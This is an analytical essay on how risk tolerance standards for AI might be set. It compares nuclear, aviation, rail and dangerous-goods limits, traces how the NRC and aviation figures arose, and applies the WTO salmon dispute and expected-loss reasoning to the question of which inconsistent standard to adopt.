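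Shame depends on identifying with whoever is responsible. After a train crash, people may feel ashamed to live in a rich country where a driver's response to a light and a bell is all that prevents a collision. Companies and regulators feel something similar. A rail regulator cannot tell train companies to give their safety budgets to the health service, and it will want as few deaths as possible on its own network, however many people die on the roads.

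In all of this, Wolff is describing what influences people's attitudes to risk. He allows that, once the account is complete, society might decide that these factors are "nonsense" and that only saving lives cost-effectively matters, but writes, "Here I take no view". He also doesn't assume that spending on safety is always the right response to fear or shame. The rail case therefore shows that the irrationality argument is incomplete, but not that £100 million per life would have been money well spent.

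### How the features apply to AI

Together, Wolff and Hansson mention most of the features people cite to justify unequal standards. AI systems differ so much in these features that the same reasoning leads to a different standard for each use.

| Feature | Driving | A program that reads mammograms | A superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Drivers choose the risk; pedestrians have less choice | A patient can ask for a human reading | Almost nobody can refuse |
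| Benefit to those at risk | Direct | Direct | Uncertain, and perhaps very unequal |
| Control | Drivers have a good deal | A doctor can check the result | None, if the system escapes human control |
| Reversibility | Each crash is limited | A hospital can withdraw the program | Extinction is permanent |
| Deaths at once | Usually one or a few | Usually one, though a fault could affect many patients | Possibly everyone |

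Consent is the hardest of these to turn into a rule. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people, and asks when something else can override it. Requiring everyone's agreement would be too strict, since any resident of a town could veto all its traffic. But allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms would let a factory poison its neighbours for the profit of people far away.

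Hansson's solution is to look at the whole system of risks that people impose on one another. I may endanger you by driving if you may endanger me in the same way and we both gain from the arrangement. The risks and benefits we exchange don't have to be identical. For example, we might each live near a factory that makes something the other uses. But a society could still put most of the danger on a poor class that is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be fair as well as beneficial to each person in it.

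Human extinction would kill even someone who never uses AI and lives in a country with no AI industry. Under Hansson's rule, a developer would have to show why it may put that particular person at risk, and large profits or faster research elsewhere would not be enough. Bostrom's argument could justify the risk, since a cure for ageing would be worth a great deal to almost anyone, but only if the person could expect to receive it. The rule sets no numerical limit, so it could prohibit a fairly small risk if the benefits went to a few shareholders and permit a larger one if everybody shared them.

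The number of deaths matters partly because people justify relying on averages by pointing out that chance variations tend to cancel out over many events. Over thousands of crashes, for example, seat-belt laws that reduce expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300 will actually save about a hundred people a year. Hansson contrasts this with a single choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The first option has the lower expected toll, 0.05 deaths against 0.1, but nobody can know which will lead to fewer deaths, and he sees no compelling reason to follow the average in such a case.

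Grouping many decisions together can restore the case for using averages, but he points out that some disasters, such as nuclear war, are too large to average out, however many decisions are grouped. Extinction is plainly another, so treating a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of extinction as equivalent to 80 deaths a year needs some other defence. This weakens Bostrom's case for haste and calculations in favour of delay equally.

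AI may also bring dangers that nobody has thought of. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), Hansson compares making decisions about new technology to entering an unexplored jungle, and complains that risk analysts act as if they were playing roulette with known odds. But not every imaginable danger deserves attention. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert all the water on Earth into polywater and end life. Polywater turned out not to exist, but scientists might never have learned this if they had heeded the warning and stopped their experiments.

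Hansson suggests four signs that an unknown danger is worth taking seriously: acting involves much more uncertainty than not acting, the technology is new in kind, its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and it interferes with a complex system that people may be unable to restore. A superintelligent system would show all four, while a program that reads mammograms shows at most the second, novelty, and only weakly. However, experiments on AI may be the only way to find out whether a feared danger is real, as they were with polywater.

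The cause of a risk, one of Wolff's variables, also matters. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a pathogen, the deaths would result from malice, and many people think society should prevent such deaths first. Wolff defines recklessness as knowing that an action could cause harm without taking this properly into account. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 and carries on regardless could be accused of recklessness. Either cause might justify spending more to prevent deaths from AI than to prevent the same number from a natural epidemic.

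Most of these considerations support strict treatment of the most powerful systems, and none of them depends on a precedent. If governments repealed every nuclear safety rule, extinction would be just as permanent and people would be just as unable to refuse the risk. The considerations therefore hold even if the nuclear number is arbitrary, but they can't be used to decide whether the limit for AI should be 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

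A supporter of the nuclear standard could try to fill that gap by arguing that AI resembles nuclear power. Reactors also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and an accident can make land uninhabitable for a long time. If those are the features that matter, the nuclear figure might be the best available starting point, whether or not it is the strictest.

### Whether the features can excuse anything

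Any two activities differ, so anyone defending a lax rule can always find a difference to cite. A chemical company can say its products are useful, an airline can say its passengers chose to fly, and an AI developer can say its technology is unprecedented. If every such difference justified a different standard, no two standards could be inconsistent, and the claim that different risks deserve different standards could be used to defend any existing rule.

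Preventing this means checking whether a feature really differs between the two activities, and whether it matters enough to account for the gap. A common explanation for the gap between rail and road, that drivers choose their risk and control their cars, does badly on the first test. Only about 2,000 of the 3,500 people who died on British roads each year were in cars. Many of the rest were pedestrians and cyclists, who had no more control over the car that hit them than a passenger has over a train.

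The 100,000-fold gap between limits on accidents that kill a thousand people is even harder to explain by consent, control or the number killed at once. The number killed is the same in every case, and most of these limits protect neighbours and passers-by who never agreed to the risk and cannot control it, so these factors explain very little of the gap. Differences in benefits, the cost of safety or how much activity each limit covers might explain more, but that would need evidence.

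Even where risks differ in a relevant feature, the size of the extra weight can be hard to justify. In one official case, Britain doubled the value of preventing a death from cancer to account for fear. The railways also gave extra weight to accidents that killed several people at once. But justifying the proposed train system on safety grounds alone would have required a weight of about 100, compared with 2 for cancer. Someone who thinks that fear, blame and shame together deserve that much weight should be willing to apply it to other risks that people dread, and to pay for it.

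Distributing risk fairly can lead to more deaths. Hansson imagines a gas leak that one repairman could stop, though he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just afterwards. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman is sent and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to expose one man to so much danger. That may be right, but refusing means accepting about nine more expected deaths for the sake of fairness.

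Fear and shame are especially easy to misuse because they depend on publicity. If the public's fear of trains justifies strict rules for trains, then its comfort with another technology would justify lax rules for that technology, and a company could lower its own safety standard by advertising. Reversibility and the number of people at risk are harder to manipulate. A regulator who bases the standard for AI on its features should choose those features, and how much weight to give each, before calculating the limit they imply.

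## How the nuclear and aviation numbers were chosen, and whether they are met

The inconsistency argument rests on the assumption that the strictest regimes reflect what a society demands when it thinks carefully about a catastrophe. American nuclear regulators did deliberate for years over some of their safety goals, but the one quoted most often in arguments about AI was a late addition, and they gave up trying to define it in 1993. Aviation regulators got their figure from a short calculation that includes an admitted guess. Airlines as a whole meet the aviation goal, but the world's reactors have had large releases about a hundred times as often as the American guideline allows.

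### One in a million before 1986

In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by how often they could release a given amount of radioactive iodine. American officials soon adopted a single frequency, one per million reactor-years, without deciding which accident it applied to, and the NRC's history records four versions.

| Year | Source | What should happen less than once per million reactor-years |
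|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Staff of the NRC's predecessor | An accident that gives someone a whole-body dose above 25 rem |
| 1976 | The regulator's advisory committee on reactor safety | An accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner |
| 1986 | The NRC's commissioners | A "large release", which they did not define |
| 1999 | The electricity industry, for new designs | A dose above 25 rem half a mile from the reactor |

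A dose of 25 rem is too low to make most people feel ill, while the crash of a mid-sized airliner could kill a hundred. Officials kept the same number even though the accident it applied to became far worse, which suggests they chose it as a round figure for "very rare".

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the advisory committee urged the NRC to adopt numerical goals, and two official inquiries asked the agency to explain how safe it thought reactors should be. Many organisations responded with proposals. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982), a RAND Corporation study, compared about 90 criteria proposed over ten years. Across these criteria, the tolerable frequency of a core melt ranged from 1 in 2 million to about 1 in 220 per reactor-year.

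The reasons varied as much as the numbers. One team took 1% of the yearly death rate of ten-year-old white girls, the lowest of any group, and got a limit of 1 in a million a year. Another proposal used the variation in natural background radiation across the country and reached a limit 20 times looser. Solomon and Nelson concluded that very different criteria could have equally plausible justifications, and that people sometimes reached the same number for different reasons.

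### Starr's target

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that broad democratic deliberation produced America's safety thresholds, and they give Chauncey Starr's figures for nuclear power as an example. They quote Starr's design target as both 10⁻⁸ deaths a year per person and 0.1 deaths a year per million people. These differ by a factor of ten, because 10⁻⁸ deaths per person equals 0.01 deaths per million people.

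The mistake originated with Starr. The abstract of his original proposal, in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), contains both forms, and the NRC's history repeats them. The intended target was almost certainly 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million. Solomon and Nelson list that figure, and Starr described the target as about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards, which people at the time commonly put at 1 in a million a year.

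Starr's proposal is a weak example of democratic deliberation. Starr worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, and wanted the NRC to rely heavily on plant owners' financial interest in not wrecking their reactors. Starr also proposed compensating people who lived near a plant. The NRC adopted neither figure. Solomon and Nelson doubted the figures would have been much use, because they were so far apart that the gap might cancel out the benefit of having a number.

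### How the NRC set its health objectives

The NRC's own work provides better evidence of deliberation. Its advisory committee produced a trial set of goals in 1980, partly by comparing nuclear power with coal. The committee cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generated, a little more than a large reactor produces in a year. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output and aim for fewer than 2. This comparison passes Hansson's test because coal and nuclear power are real alternatives.

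In 1981 the NRC held two workshops for people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published draft goals for comment in February 1982, issued a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial, and adopted the final policy in August 1986. The two health objectives, with their 0.1% ceiling on added risk, survived from the first draft to the last with only small changes. With the American death rates that Kim and Kim cite, the calculation is:

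- Accidental death: 5 in 10,000 a year × 0.001 = 5 in 10 million a year
- Fatal cancer: 19 in 10,000 a year × 0.001 = about 2 in a million a year

The death rates come from statistics, but the commissioners chose the 0.1%. Many industry commenters asked for 1%, which would have made both objectives ten times looser, and the commissioners refused. They explained that 0.1% was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern about the plant, but added that a plant exceeding 0.1% would not necessarily impose a significant risk. The same explanation would have supported 0.05% or 0.3% almost as well.

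Because the objectives are tied to background risk, a plant is allowed to expose its neighbours to more risk if more of them die of cancer for other reasons. Kim and Kim note that this is happening in South Korea, which uses the same 0.1% rule and has a rising cancer death rate.

The health objectives also place no limit on how many people one accident may kill. The 1983 version averaged cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, and the final version averages it over everyone within 10 miles. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that such an average does not depend on the number of people exposed, so the cancer objective limits individual risk, although the NRC had presented it as a goal for society. An AI standard based on the health objectives would therefore need a separate limit on mass death.

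### Why nobody could define a large release

The large-release guideline, whose number campaigners now cite, was in neither the 1982 draft nor the 1983 trial version, so the years of public comment on the health objectives did not cover it. The advisory committee recommended it in a letter of 15 April 1986, eleven days before the Chernobyl disaster. The commissioners included it in the final policy that August as a proposal for their staff to examine.

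The staff had to define a "large" release, and in 1989 they suggested any release that could cause one early death outside the plant. The commissioners wanted a definition that did not depend on each site's weather or population. Their secretary, Chilk (1990), told the staff in *SECY-89-102* that the guideline was stricter than either health objective, but by less than a factor of ten, and that people had generally accepted it as a simple goal.

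That December, in *Formulation of a Large Release Definition and Supporting Rationale* (Taylor, 1990), the agency's head of operations considered two ways to define a large release without reference to the site. One was to count any severe accident in which the containment building failed early or the radioactive material bypassed it. But engineers disagreed about what counted as "early" and even as "failure". At the Surry plant in Virginia, the estimated frequency was 5 in a million a year for accidents that bypassed the containment and 3 in 10 million a year for early failures. Surry would meet the guideline only if bypasses were excluded, although its risk to neighbours was well within the health objectives.

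Taylor preferred to fix an amount of radioactive material, large enough to cause at least one early death at a typical site. But this would not bring the guideline into line with the health objectives. A neighbour's yearly risk from large releases is their frequency, f, multiplied by the average chance, p, that a release kills someone living within a mile. To match the objective for accidental death,

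f × p = 5 × 10⁻⁷

If f is one in a million, p has to be one half, so the guideline matches the objective only if a "large" release kills half of the people within a mile. The highest value of p in the NRC's study of five plants was 0.03, according to Kim and Kim. At that value, the guideline is about 17 times stricter than the objective. If a release counted as large when it killed one in a thousand of the people within a mile, the guideline would be 500 times stricter.

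In 1993 the staff reported that, at one in a million, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The advisory committee agreed that the staff should stop. A definition stricter than the goals the commissioners had adopted would in effect replace them, and one that matched them would be redundant. The commissioners ended the work that June.

The guideline's defenders reasonably reply that it was strict because it covered harms that the health objectives leave out. Taylor cited calculations for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, which suggested that a release just large enough to cause an early death would also cause about a thousand cancer deaths later, cost a billion dollars in protective measures outside the plant and make ten square miles of land unusable for a long time. The NRC considered adding a goal for contaminated land around 2000 and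 again after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but never adopted one. The staff showed that the guideline was inconsistent with the health objectives, but that does not prove it was too strict.

### What replaced the guideline

For existing reactors, the staff proposed two targets in its place. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the containment should fail in no more than 1 in 10 of those accidents. Together, the targets allow one containment failure in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the old guideline allowed a large release.

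In 1997 the staff set a figure of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for large early releases, which are those that happen before people nearby can evacuate. They derived it from the health objective. If the chance that such a release kills a given neighbour (p) is 0.03, the neighbour's risk of death is 3 in 10 million a year, just under the 5 in 10 million that the objective allows.

A later head of operations, Callan (1998), recommended deleting the old guideline from the policy in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*. In 2001 the commissioners declined to issue a revised version, so the policy still has its 1986 text, including the figure of one in a million. Regulators also still use large-release frequency to review new designs, until a reactor first receives fuel. Canada and Finland avoided the problem of defining a large release by using a caesium-137 threshold. Kim and Kim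 trace that threshold to another round number, 0.1% of the caesium-137 in the core of a fairly small reactor.

None of these targets became a condition for running an American reactor. Chilk's memorandum ruled out using them as licensing standards because the estimates were too uncertain. In 1997 the NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, noted in a memorandum attached to Callan's paper that several operating plants missed the core-damage target, which was allowed because the target was only a goal.

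People who want to loosen nuclear regulation cannot blame the one-in-a-million guideline alone for making American reactors unaffordable, since no operator had to meet it. If the regulations are too strict, the excess must be in the detailed engineering rules. The plants whose risks the NRC had reviewed by 1990 did better than the health objectives required, which is some evidence of such excess. Chilk's memorandum says that this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations".

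### Aviation's one in a billion

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains aviation's figure in its guidance on the European version of the American rule. Regulators began with the airlines' past record of about one serious accident per million flight-hours. They attributed about a tenth of those accidents to failures in the aircraft's own systems, such as its controls or electrical power. A new aircraft should do no worse, so its system failures together should cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight-hours.

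This total was hard to use, because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until engineers had analysed every system together. Regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in the guidance's own word, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ per hour × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

If an aircraft had 1,000 such possible failures, each just rare enough to meet the figure, its systems alone would cause one serious accident per million hours, the same rate as all causes combined in the original record.

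To set the figure, regulators took the safety that airlines had already achieved and required new designs to match it, without judging how much risk passengers ought to bear. Fischhoff and his colleagues called this method bootstrapping and pointed out its weakness, which is that past accident rates were not necessarily acceptable. However, passengers had continued to fly in growing numbers at that level of risk, and the figure was meant to stop new technology from making flying more dangerous.

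### The airlines' record

The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If the average flight lasts about two hours, that is one fatal accident in roughly 12 million hours. The comparison is loose because the original figure covers serious accidents, which are not always fatal, but flying has clearly become much safer.

Airlines also meet the goal for aircraft systems. The goal is no more than one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours, which allows about eight in a year with 81 million hours of flying. There were seven fatal accidents from all causes, and system failures usually cause a minority of fatal accidents.

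Aviation can have a good average safety record even if one model is dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017, and faulty activation of one automatic control system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people before regulators grounded it in March 2019. Airlines had received fewer than 400 of the aircraft. Even if all of them had flown 4,000 hours a year since May 2017, the fleet would have logged under 3 million hours, so this failure happened more than 600 times as often as the limit of one per billion flight hours allows. That limit applies only to failures classified as catastrophic. Boeing had classified this one as less severe, so it did not have to show that the fault met the limit.

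### The nuclear record

The world's power reactors have operated for more than 20,000 reactor-years. Five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. All but the Three Mile Island reactor released large amounts of radioactive material. Fukushima's release was about 100 times the threshold Canada and Finland use to define a "large" release, and Chernobyl's was about 850 times the threshold.

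| Event | Record, in about 20,000 reactor-years | American goal | How far the record exceeds the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage, counting reactors | 5, or 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 times |
| Large release, counting reactors | 4, or 1 in 5,000 | 1 in a million (1986 guideline) | 200 times |
| Large release, counting accidents | 2, or 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million (1986 guideline) | 100 times |

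A few early reactors had smaller partial melts, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Counting them would make the core-damage record worse.

Two accidents are a small sample, but bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If every reactor had exactly met the 1986 guideline, the chance of two or more large releases in 20,000 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 5,000. But the American goals did not apply to Soviet or Japanese reactors. American reactors have had one severe core-damage accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is twice the target frequency, and no large release.

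The record is much better on the health objective for accidental death. Acute radiation sickness killed 28 plant workers and firefighters at Chernobyl in 1986, but no member of the public there, and it killed nobody at Fukushima. No neighbour of a nuclear power plant is known to have died promptly from radiation, even though large releases have been far more frequent than the guideline allows. This fits the staff's finding that the guideline was much stricter than the objective. But the objective does not cover evacuation or later cancers. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes around Fukushima, and Chernobyl exposed many more to a risk of cancer years later.

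Supporters of nuclear power object that this record comes mostly from old plants. Chernobyl's reactor had a dangerously unstable design and no Western-style containment building. Fukushima's reactors dated from the 1970s and stood behind a sea wall that was too low. According to the NRC's history, the estimated risk from new designs is at least ten times lower than for reactors now operating.

The objection is partly right, because a new reactor with a strong containment is very unlikely to fail in the way Chernobyl did. But new plants can still have serious accidents. The reactor damaged at Three Mile Island had been in commercial operation for only three months. The newest designs have only a few hundred reactor-years of operation, so the evidence that they are ten or a hundred times safer comes almost entirely from calculations.

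### Whether experience can check the nuclear figures

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that nobody can verify such calculations for reactors. Engineers cannot run a test long enough to observe a failure expected once in a million years, so they combine shorter tests with assumptions, for example that two safety systems fail independently or that they have thought of every way an accident could start. If an assumption is wrong, the true risk could be far higher than the calculated one, and engineers could not tell from the calculation.

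Downer accepts that airliners are extremely reliable but explains this differently. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, and investigators study each crash. This has let the industry find hidden faults over decades of experience, including many fatal accidents. Experience also shows whether the aircraft are as safe as engineers expected. Reactors are too few and too varied to improve in the same way, and a society could not tolerate the accidents it would have to learn from.

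If no accident happens in N years of operation, statisticians can be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below about 3/N. Confirming a rate below one in a million would therefore take 3 million reactor-years without an accident, or about 7,500 years with 400 reactors. At the 2024 rate of flying, the world's airlines would need between four and five months without an accident caused by a system failure to confirm that such accidents happen less than once in 10 million flight hours.

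Downer's earlier article, *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), examines how experts defend their calculations after a disaster. They may say the plant was old, its operator was negligent, or the calculations never covered such an event. Any of these explanations can be true, but if experts exclude every accident as untypical, no accident can count against the figures. A regulator should be wary of the objection about old plants for the same reason.

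Calculations have still had some value. In 1975 the first major American study of reactor risk put the frequency of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper estimate of 1 in 2,500, as Solomon and Nelson report. The worldwide record since then, about 1 in 4,000, falls between the two. Experience can also provide partial checks, because near misses are more common than accidents and show how often particular safety systems fail. These checks work reasonably well for core damage but are much weaker for large releases, which are rarer and often depend on an earthquake or flood that disables several barriers at once. Taylor reported that all five plants in the NRC's study could meet the one-in-a-million guideline, under the definition that required an early death, but this covered only accidents that began inside the plant, which excludes any caused by a tsunami, as Fukushima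 was.

### Careful judgement or convenient numbers

The health objectives are the best evidence that a strict standard can reflect a considered public judgement. The NRC worked on them for about six years, invited critics as well as industry, and refused industry's request to make them ten times looser. It is harder to show that the public itself chose the numbers. The advisory committee had suggested asking Congress for its views, but appointed commissioners made the final decision and gave little explanation for the 0.1% figure. The health objectives therefore give the inconsistency argument some support, but advocates who cite the large-release guideline instead are relying on a figure that regulators proposed for study, failed to define and stopped using for existing plants.

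The nuclear health objectives and the aviation figure are less arbitrary than the cancer threshold that Mantel said he pulled out of a hat, though people who think strict numbers are arbitrary can point to the 0.1%, the 100 failure conditions and the changing meaning of one in a million. The health objectives and the aviation figure both start from a risk people already bore and take a chosen fraction of it, which narrows the range of defensible answers. A reactor held to 1% instead of 0.1% would still add little to its neighbours' risk of accidental death, but hardly anyone would call the added risk insignificant at 100%, which would double it.

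The accident record creates a problem for the severity argument, which starts from society's tolerance for a reactor accident. The guideline is one large release per million reactor-years, but the actual rate has been about one per 10,000, and most countries with nuclear power kept their reactors, although Germany and a few others decided to close theirs. A limit for AI based on the risk societies have lived with would therefore be about 100 times looser than one based on the guideline. Supporters of the argument can reply that people did not accept Chernobyl or Fukushima just by continuing to use electricity from reactors. Fischhoff and his colleagues made the same objection to inferring acceptable risk from past behaviour. Supporters would then be relying on the guideline as a statement of what regulators wanted, whether or not any reactor has met it.

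The way these numbers were derived supports setting different standards for different risks. Aviation's figure depends on the airlines' accident rate, the share of accidents that aircraft systems caused and a guess about how many ways an aircraft can fail. None of these has an obvious counterpart in an AI model, so a one-in-a-billion limit for AI would lack the reasoning behind the aviation figure. The NRC's method is easier to transfer, because people face background risks of death whatever technology is regulated. A regulator could limit the risk AI adds to a fraction of those background risks, but would still have to choose the fraction and set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

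## Which way an inconsistency should be resolved

British limits on the transport of dangerous goods tolerate an accident that kills a thousand people 100,000 times as often as Swiss limits on fixed installations do. Anyone who calls this inconsistent is pointing out that three claims cannot all be true:

1. The British limit is right.
2. The Swiss limit is right.
3. No relevant difference between the activities justifies the gap.

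The British and Swiss limits cannot both be right if no relevant difference exists between the risks, but this inconsistency does not show which of the three claims to drop. Someone who levels up rejects the British limit, and someone who levels down rejects the Swiss one. People who think different risks deserve different standards reject the claim that no relevant difference exists. A regulator could also reject both limits and choose a number in between.

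The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic concerns which claims follow from which, while reasoning is deciding what to believe. Suppose someone believes that the nuclear standard is right for every industry, and also that applying it everywhere would close every chemical works. Logic does not oblige this person to support the closures, because they may have better reason to doubt the standard. Harman also thought it could be reasonable to live with an inconsistency for a time if there was no good way to remove it.

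Belief-revision theory, a branch of logic that dates from the 1980s, resolves a conflict between beliefs by dropping the least entrenched one, meaning the one a person would be least reluctant to give up. But the theory takes as given how entrenched each belief is. A risk limit can be entrenched because a lot of evidence supports it, or only because many regulators have copied it. To tell these apart, a regulator could look at where each limit came from, how bad each possible mistake would be, how the cases compare side by side, or how each limit compares with an outside benchmark.

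### Australia's salmon rules

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food, animal and plant health measures has a rule against inconsistent risk tolerances (Article 5.5), because governments sometimes use strict health rules to protect local producers from competition. A dispute between Canada and Australia tested the rule in the 1990s.

Australia had banned uncooked salmon in 1975 to keep out foreign fish diseases. But it let in frozen herring for use as bait, and live ornamental fish for aquariums, although both could carry some of the same diseases. Canada complained, and a WTO panel ruled against Australia. Australia appealed, and the organisation's Appellate Body upheld most of the ruling in a report, WTO's *Australia* (1998). A government breaks Article 5.5 only if it meets three conditions:

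1. It chooses different levels of protection in comparable situations.
2. The differences are arbitrary or unjustifiable.
3. The differences result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

Australia argued that situations were comparable only if they involved both similar diseases and similar consequences. The Appellate Body held that either was enough, and that one shared disease was sufficient. The differences in treatment were arbitrary because the evidence suggested that bait herring and ornamental fish were at least as risky as salmon.

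The Appellate Body relied on several warning signs that the ban was really a trade barrier. The gap between a total ban and free entry was large, and Australia had no proper risk assessment to support it. A draft government report in 1995 had recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions, but the final version in 1996 recommended keeping the ban without a good explanation. The panel suspected pressure from the Australian salmon industry. The panel had also listed discrimination between salmon and other fish as a sign, but the Appellate Body rejected this because it counted the same inconsistency twice.

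The ruling on Article 5.5 let Australia resolve the inconsistency in either direction. The WTO report confirms that a government may choose its own level of protection, even zero risk, so under that article Australia could have kept the salmon out and banned the bait and aquarium fish too. But a separate article required a proper risk assessment for the salmon ban, which meant evaluating how likely a disease was to arrive and spread, not just showing that it might.

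In July 1999 Australia moved in both directions, lifting its salmon ban and tightening quarantine requirements for several other species of fish, according to *Australia measures affecting importation of salmon*, a summary by the country's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Farmers Weekly's *Australia backs down on salmon imports* reported that exporters had to remove the salmon's heads and guts, wash the fish and have them inspected. Taylor (2000), in *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*, notes that Australia announced new policies the same day for other marine fish, which include herring, and for live ornamental fish. Canada also challenged the new salmon rules, but a panel upheld all but one provision and found them in line with the rules for comparable fish.

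The two governments later settled the rest of the dispute. A footnote to the settlement letter from Australia's ambassador (Raby, *Dispute Settlement*) lists the sale of imported salmon scraps to bait shops as an unacceptable risk. So the same fish could be safe enough to sell as food but too dangerous to sell as bait, which goes straight into the water where other fish live.

Australia assessed each kind of fish and set rules to match, rather than applying the strictest or laxest of its existing rules to everything. The inconsistency was a good reason to carry out those assessments, but the assessments determined which way to resolve it.

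However, Australia faced more pressure to relax its salmon rules than to tighten its bait rules. Canada had threatened a 100% surtax on A$60 million of Australian goods if the salmon ban stayed, and no exporter had a similar reason to demand stricter rules for bait. Article 5.5 also treats an unexplained strict rule as a possible favour to local industry. A safety regulator would have to be equally suspicious of unexplained lax rules, which can also be favours to industry.

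### Where each standard came from

One way to decide which standard to change is to ask how each arose, and to discount any that resulted from neglect, panic or lobbying. A standard is evidence of how much risk to tolerate only if regulators would probably have set a different one had the facts been different. If Australia's salmon farmers would have obtained their ban on imports whether or not the imports were dangerous, the ban is not evidence of how dangerous they were.

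Suppose a regulator is 50% confident that a strict limit is right, and then learns that officials in another country adopted it. If those officials were careful, they might adopt such a limit 80% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The regulator's confidence should then rise to 80%. If the officials were panicking and would have adopted the limit 90% of the time whether or not it was right, the regulator's confidence should stay at 50%.

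Discounting a standard therefore removes a reason to believe it, but gives no reason to believe the opposite. The salmon ban could still have been right by luck. If lobbyists weakened an industry's rules, those rules are poor evidence, but it doesn't follow that the strictest rule elsewhere is correct.

This method can also favour either strict or lax rules. Companies have a weak incentive to prevent accidents whose damages they couldn't pay for, which is a reason to distrust lax rules. But fossil-fuel money in American politics and Germany's fear of reactors are reasons to distrust strict ones. Even a single agency's standards can have mixed histories. The US nuclear regulator's health objectives were debated for a long time, but its large-release guideline was added late.

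Most standards have something embarrassing in their history, so an investigator who closely examines only one of the two will usually find the flaws they want. A fair comparison requires examining both with equal effort. This may discredit both, in which case the regulator has to decide on other grounds.

### The cost of each mistake

A regulator who can't tell which standard is right can still ask which mistake would be worse. Let p be the probability that the strict standard is right, C the loss from being needlessly strict, and U the loss from being needlessly lax. Choosing the strict standard has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, because it is a mistake only if the lax one is right. Choosing the lax standard has an expected loss of p × U. The strict standard is the better choice if

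p × U > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C/(C + U)

| | Level up if the chance that the strict standard is right exceeds |
|---|---|
| Needless laxity is nine times as bad (U = 9C) | 10% |
| Both mistakes are equally bad (U = C) | 50% |
| Needless strictness is nine times as bad (C = 9U) | 90% |

If wrongly choosing the lax standard is nine times as bad as wrongly choosing the strict one, a regulator who is only 15% confident that the strict standard is right should still adopt it. This is a much better argument for starting AI at a strict level than any claim that the strictest regulators have the best judgement. But the same reasoning favours the lax standard if wrongly choosing the strict one is nine times as bad, even when the regulator is 85% confident that the strict one is right.

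A strict limit on AI can do harm even if it turns out to be right, because any delay postpones the benefits. Suppose the delay loses K lives, and the limit saves D lives if the danger is real. If the limit turns out to be unnecessary, imposing it loses K lives. If it turns out to be necessary, failing to impose it loses D − K lives, because the limit would have saved D but the delay would have lost K. C + U is therefore D, and the strict limit is worth having if the chance that the danger is real exceeds K/D.

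For example, suppose a limit delays advanced AI by a year and, if the danger is real, removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction for ten years. That chance amounts to 8 million expected deaths a year, so D is about 80 million. The result then depends on how many of the world's 60 million yearly deaths AI could prevent.

| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Cost of a one-year delay | Required chance that the danger is real |
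|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 lives | Under 1% |
| 10% | 6 million lives | 7.5% |
| 50% | 30 million lives | 37.5% |

If AI could prevent half of all deaths and the limit delayed it by three years, the delay would cause 90 million deaths. That is more than the limit could prevent, so no probability would be high enough to justify the limit. These figures count only people alive today.

The formula requires an honest estimate of p. If U is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies the strict standard, so anyone who can imagine an unlimited catastrophe can demand a ban. The salmon ruling offers a partial safeguard because it required a government to evaluate how likely a disease was to arrive, rather than rely on theoretical uncertainty about whether it might. But this works badly for new technologies whose risks nobody can estimate well. A regulator who refused to act without a good estimate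 would apply the lax standard by default, regardless of how much harm each of the two mistakes would do.

The formula also assumes that the regulator must choose between two standards. A limit between them may have a lower expected loss than either, particularly if cheap precautions provide most of the safety and the rest is very expensive.

### When a mistake is irreversible

A strict standard is more attractive if the regulator can relax it later but could not undo the harm from a lax one. Suppose a needlessly strict standard causes a loss of one unit a year and would last for 20 years, so C is 20, and U, the harm from a wrongly lax standard, is also 20. The strict standard is then the better choice only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If two years of research would settle the question, and the regulator would then relax an unnecessary limit, C falls to 2 and the required probability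 drops to 2/22, or about 9%.

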